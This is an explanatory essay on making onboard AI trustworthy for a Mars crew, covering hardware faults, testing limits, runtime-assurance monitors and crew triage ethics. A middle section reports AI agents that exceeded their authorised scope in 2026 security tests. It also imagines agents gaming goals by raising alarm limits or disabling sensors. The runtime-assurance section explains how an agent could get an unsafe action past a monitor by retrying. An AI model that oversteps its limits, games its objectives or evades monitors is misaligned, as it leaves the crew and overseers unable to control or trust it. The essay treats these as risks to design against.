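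These checks might not clear a fault that lingers, like the one that produced 39 birds. To deal with such a fault, the ship's software could regularly ask the AI a question with a known answer and reload the model from a clean copy on disk if the answer is wrong. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) also uses a clean copy, to find which part of a damaged model has changed. Reloading a 48-gigabyte model at two gigabytes a second would take 24 seconds, during which the crew would have no assistant.

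Engineers can also harden a computer against radiation, but one expert told Tech Briefs that this "takes 10 years and millions of dollars", and hardened machines are usually several generations behind. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) sensibly treats hardening as a choice to make separately for each function. A hardened computer with simple software could run the air supply, while the AI runs on faster commercial chips that the crew can restart without risk. The Spaceborne Computer's software cuts power and speed when radiation is high, according to ISS National Lab's *Supercomputing in Space*. If a Mars ship did the same, its medical assistant would be slowest during a solar storm, when the crew might be ill.

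### When the ship and its crew no longer match the training data

An AI can fail even when its hardware works perfectly if the conditions it meets differ from the data it learned from, a problem called distribution shift. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars in January 2024 because its navigation software tracked features on the ground and the sand below had very few. The software was not a learned model in the modern sense, but it failed for the same reason, because its designers had expected rougher terrain. Ingenuity had by then made 72 flights instead of the planned five, which shows that a system can work well for years before it meets conditions it cannot handle.

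In weightlessness, fluid moves towards the head, which swells the face and fills the neck veins. On Earth, full neck veins are a sign of heart failure, so a model trained only on patients on Earth might flag heart disease in a healthy astronaut. A model that learned to ignore this sign could make the worse error of missing a real case.

Sensors drift gradually as they age. Suppose a pressure sensor's reading rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each month. After 30 months it is three standard deviations too high. A detector that sounds when a reading is four standard deviations from normal gave a false alarm about once in 16,000 readings at launch, but now gives one about every six readings. It is also less sensitive to leaks, because the pressure must now fall by seven standard deviations instead of four to trigger it. A repair can cause the same problem suddenly if the spare pump runs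 warmer than the old one.

Changes like these could cause the drop in readiness level that the National Academies warn of. A system that had passed its flight tests could deserve no more trust than a prototype, even though nothing in it had broken. The systems most at risk are probably models that learned from Earth data about bodies, fluids or terrain. By contrast, a fixed limit on cabin pressure means the same on Mars as in Houston, provided the sensor is accurate.

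The best protection is data collected during the mission. Each astronaut could have a scan and blood tests soon after launch and every month after that, so that the software can compare them with their own records from space. At half an hour per person, this would take two hours a month for a crew of four. Recalibrating gas sensors requires bottles of reference gas, which add mass. The crew would also have to log every repair in the software, and someone would have to check the new readings before the model used them as its baseline.

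### Three copies of the same mistake

Voting among three chips works well against radiation because a particle rarely hits all three in the same way. It doesn't correct a mistake the model learned in training, since three copies of one model will give the same wrong answer, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

If each copy is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

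3p² − 2p³.

If the copies share all their errors, the vote is wrong with probability p, just as a single copy would be. The table uses invented error rates and counts a vote as wrong whenever two or more copies are wrong.

| Wrong answers per million | One copy | Three copies, independent errors | Three copies, one error in ten shared | Three copies, all errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware error (p = 0.01%) | 100 | 0.03 | 10 | 100 |
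| Mistake in diagnosis (p = 5%) | 50,000 | 7,250 | 10,900 | 50,000 |

Voting loses most of its benefit against rare errors if even a small fraction of them are shared. When one hardware error in ten is shared, voting makes the system 10 times safer, compared with more than 3,000 times safer when none are.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 after the same software error disabled both of its navigation computers, which ran identical software. A number grew too large for the space that programmers had given it. The backup computer failed first, and the main computer failed 72 milliseconds later. The rocket veered off course and broke up within a minute.

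Backup computers that run different software give some protection, but different programs can still fail together. The Space Shuttle had four computers running the same program and a fifth running one written by a separate team. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students independently write 27 versions of one program, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Language models have a similar problem, perhaps because they learn from much the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests. A second model from another company would still catch some mistakes, but it would double the memory needed, and the crew would have to settle the disagreements.

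Even very different programs can all fail if they rely on the same faulty sensors. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze at almost the same position on a Lufthansa Airbus climbing out of Bilbao. The flight computers used the two matching readings and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent, and technicians on the ground helped them find which units to switch off. A Mars ship could guard against this by measuring the same thing in different ways, such as checking a pressure gauge against the behaviour of a valve, but each extra instrument adds mass and can itself fail.

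The most serious case for a crew is the failure of an AI that both runs the life support and diagnoses its faults. In June 2007 the main computers in the ISS's Russian segment, each with three redundant channels, crashed together. These computers helped control the station's orientation and some of its life-support equipment. Damp had corroded a connection in a unit that could cut the power to all of them, and the crew eventually bypassed the unit with a cable. Until then, a docked Shuttle helped hold the station steady while engineers on two continents worked on the problem.

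If the crew's diagnostic software had also run on those computers, it would have failed just when they needed it. The software should therefore have its own computer, power supply and, where possible, sensors. The crew would also need simple manual controls for air and cooling, and regular practice with them, because people lose the skill when a machine usually does the work.

### Updates sent from Earth

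Engineers can correct some of these failures from Earth. In 2013, six months after Curiosity landed on Mars, its main computer failed to enter sleep mode as planned. According to JPL, tests in a simulator pointed to corrupted memory, and controllers switched the rover to its backup computer. Universe Today reported at the time that a cosmic ray was the most likely cause.

But remote changes have also ended missions. In November 1982, controllers sent the Viking 1 lander new instructions for charging its batteries and accidentally overwrote the data that pointed its antenna at Earth. They never regained contact. The harm may also come months later. In June 2006, controllers wrote data to the wrong memory address on Mars Global Surveyor. The orbiter worked normally until November, when the error left a battery exposed to the Sun and the battery overheated.

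Mistakes in a software update are harder to find when the software is a learned model. A programmer can compare two versions of ordinary code line by line, but retraining may change billions of weights at once. An update that improves the diagnosis of kidney stones could make the diagnosis of appendicitis worse, and the crew would have to relearn when to trust the software. A forged update from an attacker would be even more dangerous, so the ship must verify the source of every update.

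Refusing all updates would leave the crew with known faults for three years. A safer policy is to test each update on a copy of the ship's computer on Earth, then run it aboard beside the old version for a few weeks without giving it any authority. The crew should keep the old version and accept no changes shortly before a landing or a communications blackout. Storing a second model is easy, but sending a 48-gigabyte one at a steady two megabits a second would take about 53 hours.

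### Agents that go beyond their authority

An AI agent may also do things that nobody authorised, even when its hardware and training data are sound. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had exceeded their authorised scope during security tests and reached the computers of real organisations. METR, which investigated OpenAI's case, thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test would score them. The UK's AI Security Institute has seen similar behaviour in simulations.

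These incidents are weak evidence of how often an onboard agent would misbehave. The tests involved hacking, which a medical or cooling assistant would not need to do, and a closed system on a ship has no internet to reach anyone else through. The onboard model would probably also be smaller and less capable than the ones tested.

An agent on a spacecraft could likewise pursue a goal by means that nobody intended. If told to reduce alarms, it might raise the alarm limits instead of fixing the fault. If told to save power, it might turn off the sensor that would have revealed its mistake. A closed network does not prevent this, because the valves, alarms and records that matter most to the crew are inside it. The laboratories could stop their agents and investigate for weeks, but a crew could not do that with an agent that controlled its air.

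The limits on what an agent can do should therefore lie outside the model. If the agent receives cooling data through a one-way link, it cannot move a valve, whatever its output. Lopez-Francos and colleagues' prototype already puts a fixed program between the language model and the equipment. Such a program could also keep a record that the agent cannot edit.

That design requires the crew to approve most changes to the ship, which takes time. Forty requests a day at two minutes each would take 80 minutes a day, or more than one working day a week, and people who approve that many soon stop reading them carefully. The fixed program would also have to relax the limits if the whole crew fell unconscious.

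## How such a system can be tested before departure and checked in flight

Before an agency lets onboard software make decisions that could kill a crew, it needs evidence that fatal mistakes are rare. The most direct test is to run the software many times and count the failures. Bad software usually fails early, but showing that software is reliable enough for a Mars crew can take centuries.

### Counting trials without a failure

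Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. It then survives n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is only 5 per cent, a run of n successes gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure probability is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

To be 95 per cent confident that software has less than a 1 per cent chance of a fatal failure in a three-year mission, an agency would need about 300 missions without a fatal failure. That is about 7.8 million hours of operation, or 890 years. A hundred copies running side by side could finish in about nine years. If one mission ended in a fatal failure, the number needed would rise to about 470.

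Testing takes less time if engineers count emergencies instead of hours, which suits software that only diagnoses faults. At the ISS rate, a three-year mission would average 5.1 urgent incidents. If every mishandled incident were fatal, the software could mishandle only about 0.2 per cent of them. To show that it meets this limit, engineers would have to run about 1,500 simulated emergencies without a fatal mistake. At an hour each, one simulator could run them in nine weeks.

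However, the test emergencies must be independent and a fair sample of what the ship would meet. Suppose engineers make 1,500 of them by varying 50 basic faults 30 times each, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula for grouped samples, they count as only 1,500/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 97 independent trials. Even if the system handled every one correctly, its failure rate could still be 3 per cent per emergency, which would mean a risk of about 15 per cent over the mission.

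### The argument over ultra-reliable software

Software engineers worked out the limits of such testing in the early 1990s, as computers took over the controls of airliners. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested at once would still run for an average of 114 years before one failed.

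They examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The second is to let several separately written programs vote, but testing cannot establish that they fail independently. If two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

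Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a run without failures. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the software, the chance that it will work for a further time t after working for a time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An AI that has run a ship perfectly for three years therefore has only an even chance of doing so for another three. A 99 per cent chance requires 297 years of perfect operation. This is less than the 890 years needed to be 95 per cent confident of that reliability, because it averages over the observer's uncertainty. An observer with good reasons to trust the software needs less testing, but most of the final confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

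Both arguments assume that the failure rate is constant, that the test inputs represent real use and that testers can reliably recognise a wrong answer. Butler and Finelli point out that a constant rate makes the tester's job easier, but that assumption is doubtful for a ship whose parts and crew change over three years.

A Mars mission, however, does not need software as reliable as an airliner's. A 1 per cent risk over three years is about four failures in 10 million hours, nearly 400 times the limit of one in a billion hours often used in civil aviation. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If software received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing might be enough even for their very strict target. The exception does not cover flight controls, but a medical assistant or a fault diagnoser comes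 much closer to qualifying. For these, the slow part would be marking the answers, since specialists would have to judge 1,500 responses to emergencies that may have no single right solution.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computers now make very large simulated tests possible. The main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that marks the answers. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. Some practitioners they respected rejected probabilities for design faults altogether and thought such figures encouraged self-delusion.

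That criticism has some merit, because a confidence level is easy to misread. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to reason cautiously from an expert's claim that might be wrong. Suppose an expert is 95 per cent sure that the chance of a fatal failure is at most 1 per cent. In the worst case, the software is certain to fail if the expert is wrong, so the overall risk could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 per cent, mostly because of doubt about the evidence.

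### Code coverage and proofs

Testers of ordinary critical software measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that their tests have exercised, because an unexercised branch may hide a bug. But a neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and the same lines run for every input. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage doesn't measure. Testing a medical model on a single patient's record could therefore give full coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the model would handle the next patient.

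Some researchers have counted how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that increasing this number made test sets worse at finding defects. Even a network of 300 neurons, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, far too many to test.

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input within a stated range. The verifier calculates bounds on the outputs those inputs could produce. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the range into smaller parts and tries again, until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time.

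Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) checked whether neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions always follow certain rules. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs. The researchers proved, for instance, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also found a case in which a network broke a different rule.

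Researchers have proved similar properties for a simulated spacecraft. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that steers one satellite to dock with another in two dimensions. Their team and Stanford researchers proved that the satellite would always dock from any starting point in a bounded region and never arrive above a safe speed. They regard this proof as state of the art, but it covers a system with few inputs, few actions and simple motion.

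Verification tools improve through an annual competition that compares them on standard hardware. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. This year's contest was held in Lisbon. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that it measured the tools' speed and ability to handle larger networks. An earlier contest included an image network with 138 million parameters, but the tools had only to prove that tiny changes to a picture would not change its label.

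The medical model in Garcia and colleagues' design is more than 170 times larger than that, but its size is probably the lesser problem. To prove that it always recognises appendicitis, somebody would have to define mathematically every set of notes, scans and blood results that a patient with appendicitis could have, and nobody knows how to do that. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

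### Runtime assurance

If engineers cannot verify a complex controller, they can put it inside a simpler system that they can verify. This is called runtime assurance, and its classic form, Simplex, works in five steps.

1. The complex controller, which may be an AI, proposes an action.
2. A simple monitor reads the sensors and predicts what the action would do.
3. The monitor compares the prediction with fixed safe limits.
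4. If the prediction stays within the limits, a switch passes the action on. If it does not, the switch disconnects the complex controller.
5. A simple, verified backup takes over and keeps the system safe.

Suppose, for example, that an AI adjusts a cabin's oxygen valve to save power. The oxygen pressure must stay between 18 and 24 kilopascals, because too little impairs the crew and too much makes fires burn fiercely. In a cabin of 100 cubic metres, four people's breathing lowers the pressure by about 0.1 kilopascals an hour. Assume that a fully open valve raises it by 3 kilopascals an hour, that the backup needs up to six minutes to close the valve, and that the sensor may be wrong by 0.3 kilopascals.

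The monitor has to act before the pressure reaches 24 kilopascals. The pressure could rise by 0.3 kilopascals in six minutes, and the sensor could be off by another 0.3, so the switch must operate at a reading of 23.4. If the AI leaves the valve open at 21 kilopascals and the sensor is exact, the monitor disconnects the AI after about 48 minutes. The switch must also operate at a lower limit, which is 18.4 kilopascals if the backup needs an hour to start supplying oxygen. The backup can be a plain regulator that opens a tank below 20 kilopascals and closes it above 22.

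Engineers can test the sensor, switch and regulator thoroughly without knowing why the AI commanded the valve to open. A more refined monitor, called a filter, would adjust the valve's opening only as much as needed to stay within the limits. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues use filters of this kind, together with switches, to enforce 14 limits on simulated satellites, including limits on separation, temperature, battery charge and fuel.

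The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) lists them for one satellite controller: the predicted motion must be right, disturbances must stay within known bounds, the thrusters must perform as expected, and engineers must have verified the backup. In the oxygen example, a sensor that reads 0.8 kilopascals too low would let the true pressure reach 24.5 kilopascals before the valve closed.

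In 2005, a NASA spacecraft called DART, unrelated to the later asteroid mission, hit the satellite it was supposed to approach. Its collision-avoidance software activated before the impact but miscalculated the distance and speed because its navigation data were wrong.

An AI agent can also get an unsafe action past a monitor by trying repeatedly. If a monitor wrongly passes one unsafe action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 unsafe variations has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) seeks guarantees that hold despite such retrying. A simpler precaution is to limit the number of proposals and alert the crew after several rejections.

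### Decisions without a safe backup

Runtime assurance works only if sensors can measure the danger in time and there is a backup that is safe for long enough. Many of the decisions that worry doctors and mission planners meet neither condition.

| Decision | What a monitor can check | Available backup | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin oxygen | Oxygen pressure | Simple regulator | Good |
| Pointing the ship | Spin rate and angle to the Sun | Safe mode | Good, except during an engine burn |
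| Choice of drug | Maximum dose, allergies | Withhold the drug | Partial |
| Diagnosis | Little before the patient gets worse | None, since waiting may kill | Poor |
| Abort during a Mars landing | Height, speed, propellant | None, if an abort is also likely to kill | Poor |

The monitor can stop a drug overdose, but it cannot detect that a normal dose is of the wrong antibiotic. Withholding the drug may be safe for a mild infection but fatal in septic shock. During a landing, the safe options disappear as the vehicle descends and burns propellant. The monitor can still compare the risks of continuing and aborting, but it is then making the difficult judgement itself instead of simply checking the AI's.

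A monitor may also approve a series of steps that are each harmless but together ruin the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such monitors protect a vehicle from immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework tests whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to finish the journey. A Mars ship could make a similar check on propellant, oxygen and spare parts, though it would need a reliable forecast of how much the crew will use over the next two years.

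### A neural network that pointed a satellite

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of this approach in orbit. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, to train a controller for a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. The controller had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

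The team tested the network in steps, adding more of the real satellite each time. It ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation and others in a more detailed one. It then ran ten with the network on the flight processor and eight that also included the control electronics and the wheels that turn the satellite. In the processor tests, the team found two problems that would have been harder to fix in orbit. The network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and there was an error in the calculation of those commands.

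In flight, the network turned the sensor away from its target when the Sun came close, then behaved much as expected from the ground tests. The satellite's orientation usually differed from the simulated one by less than 5 degrees. This slightly overstates how well the flight could have been predicted, because the team reran the simulations afterwards from the satellite's actual starting position, which nobody could have known precisely in advance.

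Hobbs and colleagues also evaluated a watchdog, a statistical model that monitors the network's internal activity and predicts how well the network will perform. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, a useful warning of roughly 350 seconds before the sensor pointed more than 30 degrees away from its target. But the network was correctly abandoning its target to avoid the Sun, and the watchdog classified the situation as familiar. The test therefore does not show that the watchdog would detect a situation unlike any in its training.

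Hobbs and colleagues left the performance of their runtime-assurance filter for a later paper. Other flight experience is mostly with simpler systems. Probes have relied for decades on safe mode, a rudimentary form of runtime assurance, and the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system is a more advanced form. On the ISS, a neural network suggested routes for Astrobee, a free-flying robot, and a conventional program adjusted them to satisfy the safety limits. None of these systems had to choose a treatment or find the cause of an unfamiliar fault.

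### What simulators leave out

Simulators are good at modelling anything that follows known equations, such as orbits, rotation and gas pressure. They can also add noise to sensor readings, slow down a computer and make a chosen part fail. Robot arms and drones can imitate satellites in a laboratory, where a metre may represent a kilometre in space. At that scale, an error of one centimetre represents 10 metres, which makes the test severe for the software.

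Testing an AI that diagnoses faults requires a simulator that responds correctly to the AI's actions. Wu and colleagues call this functional fidelity. They distinguish it from physical fidelity, which is how closely a simulator looks and feels like the real ship, and psychological fidelity, which is whether it demands the same thinking. A realistic simulation of the Loop A failure would need alarms that spread from one system to others, readings that change when somebody moves a valve, and a procedure that does not produce the expected result, but a full-size cabin would add little.

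The ISS is more realistic than any simulator, but nobody can safely create a dangerous fault there. In Kintz and colleagues' study of communication delays, managers restricted complex tasks that might endanger the crew, and data from the station kept reaching the ground in real time.

Unforeseen failures are the hardest to simulate, because someone has to think of a fault before programming it. Wu and colleagues put the chance of an unanticipated major malfunction at more than 10 per cent in a 30-day mission. If that rate held for three years, the chance of at least one would be about 98 per cent. The hardware tests by Hobbs and colleagues did not yet include even foreseeable sensor or actuator faults.

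Engineers could partly test the system by having a separate team invent faults and hide them from the AI's developers. They could also replay old incidents, giving the AI only what people knew at the time. But a language model may have been trained on the accident reports, so a good score on Loop A might show only that it had memorized the answer. Unpublished incidents from other spacecraft, submarines and power stations would make better tests.

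No simulator can reproduce an astronaut's body after two years in deep space, because there are no measurements to build it from.

### Authority in stages

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which engineers do not trust AI enough to use it in flight, so it never builds the flight record that might justify their trust. An agency could narrow this gap by giving a system more authority only as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

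| Stage | Authority | Evidence it yields | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside Mission Control | None | Comparison with specialists on real alarms | Few urgent incidents |
| Uncrewed cargo flights to Mars | Control of the ship and the landing | Months in deep space, real landings | No patients, and no crew to disagree |
| Lunar missions with a crew | Acts after approval, or unless vetoed in routine work | How well people and machine correct each other | Missions are short |
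| Crewed Mars voyage | Widens one function at a time | A record on the ship itself | A mistake may be fatal |

The AI would run alongside Mission Control, receiving the same data as the controllers and recording its advice before they acted. At the ISS rates, five years would bring about 145 serious alarms but only eight or nine urgent incidents. If the AI made no mistakes, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that it misjudges fewer than about 2 per cent of alarms, but for urgent incidents they could only be confident that the figure is below about 30 per cent. When the AI and the controllers disagreed, specialists would have to simulate the outcome of the AI's choice, because only the controllers' choice would have been carried out.

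A cargo ship could carry working life support as well as supplies. NASA already has an altitude chamber with a machine that simulates human metabolism, and a similar machine on a cargo ship would let the AI manage air for a simulated crew for months. There would still be few landings to learn from. If engineers start with no knowledge of a lander, the estimated probability that its next landing succeeds, after n successes in a row, is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successful landings give an estimate of 80 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take 98. Engineers would have some evidence from tests and earlier landers, but after three landings they would still have to rely heavily on judgement.

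On lunar missions, controllers could delay their messages by 20 minutes but still step in immediately if something went wrong. This would be the first chance to measure how often real crews correct the AI's errors and how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones. The agency should plant some harmless errors in the AI's advice, because a reliable system might otherwise make too few to measure how crews respond.

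Before a Mars launch, the agency should set the conditions for each increase in the AI's authority, such as 300 correct pump restarts in simulation and 20 with the crew's approval. Otherwise, a tired crew could widen the AI's permissions to save time. The rules should also reduce its authority after a serious error or a major repair. Even then, the first crew would leave with far less evidence than the calculations above require. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society can openly accept a looser requirement early in a system's life, which is more honest than overstating what the tests show.

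### Detecting decline during the voyage

The stored questions used to check the AI for hardware damage cannot detect changes in the ship or crew, because an undamaged model will keep giving the same answers.

To detect such changes, the software has to compare its forecasts with what happens. Suppose the AI makes 200 routine forecasts a week, such as the temperature of a pump in an hour's time, and normally gets eight of them (4 per cent) badly wrong. An alert set to go off at 16 such misses in a week would give a false alarm less than once in 100 weeks on average. If the miss rate rose to 10 per cent, the alert would have about an 86 per cent chance of going off in the first week. These figures assume that the misses are independent, but one faulty sensor could spoil many forecasts at once. An alert triggered that way would still be useful, because the crew would want to know about the fault.

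A decline in the assistant's medical ability is harder to detect because a healthy crew provides hardly any cases. The assistant could predict the results of each monthly blood test, and large errors would show that its model of the astronauts' normal health was no longer accurate. This would not test whether it could still recognise a kidney stone.

After an alert, the AI should lose authority immediately, even if nobody yet knows the cause. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) sets out a similar design for satellites that decide which of their own observations to keep. When monitoring suggests that the onboard model may no longer be reliable, the satellite takes only reversible precautions and saves the evidence. Fixed rules control anything irreversible. People and computers on the ground label the data, adapt the model and sign the new version, which regains authority only after passing its tests. On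 a crewed ship, an AI that had been allowed to act unless vetoed could be limited to giving advice while the simple backup runs the equipment.

### Re-verifying an updated model

An update also invalidates some of the evidence collected before launch. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix could make the software, so a thousand successes by the old model are only weak evidence about the new one.

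Running the new model through the original 1,500 emergencies would take 50 hours at two minutes each. But if developers keep choosing the version that does best on the same test, they will eventually fit the model to the test, so each update also needs some unused cases. If the model made no serious mistakes in 300 of these, its rate of serious mistakes would probably be below about 1 per cent, which may be good enough for a system that only advises the crew but not for one that acts alone.

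Functions under runtime assurance could return to normal sooner. The oxygen monitor does not depend on the AI's reasoning, so its guarantee still holds with a new model as long as the sensor, valve and cabin are unchanged. After repairing the valve, the crew has to measure its speed again and recalculate the switching point, even if the AI is the same.

Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft AI to be trained only on the ground at first, then updated regularly from the ground, and perhaps eventually trained aboard. They offer no method for verifying a model that keeps learning in orbit. On a first Mars voyage, a copy of the model with no control over the ship could do the learning, and the crew could treat each new version as an update.

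## Who may decide which crew member is put at risk

Even a perfect AI forecast cannot settle who ought to get the last course of a drug, because the crew must still decide what it owes each patient. Suppose two astronauts need the same antibiotic, which would raise the first one's chance of survival from 50 to 80 per cent and the second one's from 20 to 60 per cent. Treating the second saves more lives on average (1.1 compared with 1.0). Treating the first gives the drug to the patient more likely to survive with it. A coin toss gives both an equal chance of getting it.

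The same problem arises when a rescue could kill the rescuer, when closing a hatch would trap someone, or when landing to do science would endanger a sick astronaut. The Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Ethics Principles* (2014) states that there are "simply no objective or value-free ways" to decide whether a benefit justifies a risk.

### Oxygen for three of four people

In *Introduction to Astronaut Bioethics*, the philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney imagine a ship five days from landing on Mars with a crew of four. Micrometeorites have caused a slow leak. Three people can live if one stops breathing immediately, but at most two can if the crew waits a day.

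These numbers fit a supply of 15 person-days, where a person-day is the oxygen one person uses in a day. Three people need all 15 to last five days. If four people use the supply for the first day, 11 person-days are left, but three people would need 12 for the other four days.

The AI should first check whether anyone has to die. An astronaut uses about 0.8 kilograms of oxygen on an ordinary day with exercise, and roughly 30 per cent less when lying still. If the estimate of 15 person-days assumes ordinary activity, four people at rest would need about 14, so all four might live. The AI could also look for oxygen in spacesuits and spare tanks, and check whether a faulty gauge is making the leak look worse than it is.

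There is also time to ask Earth. During the 55 minutes that Buckland and colleagues allow for an exchange, the fourth person would use about one of the 360 person-hours of oxygen, which is probably less than the error in the forecast.

Suppose a crew of four has tried everything and still has enough oxygen for only three. The table gives made-up probabilities that those three reach safety, assuming that either all of them survive or none do.

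| Who dies | Chance that the other three survive | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50% | 1.50 |
| Doctor | 85% | 2.55 |
| Engineer | 80% | 2.40 |
| Scientist | 90% | 2.70 |

A rule that maximises expected survivors picks the scientist. A lottery among all four averages 2.29 survivors because it sometimes kills the pilot, while a lottery that excuses the pilot averages 2.55. Excusing the pilot improves everyone's chances here, including those of the three who still have to draw, although it looks unfair. The scientist's chance of survival, for example, rises from 54 to 55 per cent.

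This is a good reason to give priority to a skill that the others need to stay alive. It does not by itself justify choosing the scientist, whose chance of survival would fall to zero so that the others' could rise to 90 per cent. Small errors in the estimates could also change the ranking. If the chance of survival without the doctor were 91 per cent instead of 85, the rule would pick the doctor. Nobody could estimate such chances that precisely before the first Mars landing.

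Each rule needs different instructions and leaves a different question for people to answer.

| Rule | What designers must tell the AI | What the AI can forecast | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Who takes part and how to draw | How many can live, and the deadline | Whether equal chances matter more than extra lives |
| Most expected survivors | How far ahead to count, and whether people already on Mars count | Each group's chance of survival | Whether one person may lose every chance so that others gain |
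| Priority for needed skills | Which tasks the others depend on | How well the others could do them | Whether skills count only for survival or also for science |
| Voluntary sacrifice | What counts as a free offer | What the crew would lose with the volunteer | Whether the others may accept, or must refuse |
| Rule agreed before launch | The rule, its trigger and who may cancel it | Whether the situation meets the trigger | Whether it binds someone who has changed their mind |

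Lin and Abney ask who would fly the landing if the captain volunteered to die, and whether a scientist's hope of finding alien life should count. They argue that crews should settle such questions in advance, because panic may impair their judgement.

### Lots, lifeboats and triage

*Survival Homicide in Space* (Freitas, 1978) describes how courts have dealt with similar choices after shipwrecks. In 1841, the crew of an overloaded lifeboat from the *William Brown* threw 14 men into the sea. When a sailor named Holmes was tried for his part, an American judge told the jury that people with an equal claim to live should draw lots if there is time. But sailors owed a duty to their passengers, so the jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter. By that reasoning, four astronauts who owe each other no special duty should draw lots, although the judge's remarks on lotteries were not needed for the verdict.

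In 1884, after the yacht *Mignonette* sank, Captain Thomas Dudley killed the sick cabin boy, Richard Parker, and the three survivors ate him. An English court convicted Dudley and his mate of murder. The court objected, among other things, that the person who stood to gain from the killing had decided whether it was necessary.

The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1928 that there is "no rule of human jettison", partly because nobody at sea can know that rescue will not come. Freitas thinks such killings might become accepted in space, where astronauts can calculate how long their air will last. But the calculation could be wrong. Suppose that the chance of a false alarm is q, and that the crew can check by waiting a day. If the alarm is false, all four live, and if it is real, two do. Ignoring the risk of the landing, waiting gives an average of

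4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

survivors, compared with three if the crew acts at once. On numbers alone, the crew should wait only if q is above 50 per cent. It might reasonably wait at 20 per cent if it thinks that killing a crewmate for nothing is worse than losing one more life through delay.

People trapped together have rarely killed one another to save air or food. In 1958, twelve miners at Springhill in Nova Scotia waited underground for six days until rescuers reached them. In 1947, 14 trapped miners at Centralia in the United States ran out of oxygen, and Freitas thinks a few might have lived if most had died sooner. An AI told to maximise expected survivors might have recommended killing in both mines, which would have been wrong at Springhill because the twelve miners survived without it.

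In *Elon Musk, Mars, and bioethics*, Szocik contrasts military ethics, which allows the group to come before the individual, with civilian ethics, which does not. This contrast is too sharp, because civilian doctors in a disaster also pass over patients they are unlikely to save. *Mars Colonization*, a paper on one-way settlement, expects settlers to adopt rules that favour the group, including rules on euthanasia and sacrificing a life. Szocik and Reiss (2022), in *The final frontier*, conclude that space raises no bioethical issues distinct from those on Earth. *What Is Space Bioethics?* lists submarines, polar stations and war zones among Szocik's comparisons.

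A Mars crew could borrow much from triage on Earth, but the crew members making the decision could have their own lives at stake. A doctor sorting patients after a disaster is not usually competing with them for treatment, whereas on a ship with four people and air for three, anyone on board who made the choice would also be one of the people who might die.

### Hatches, rescues and ending treatment

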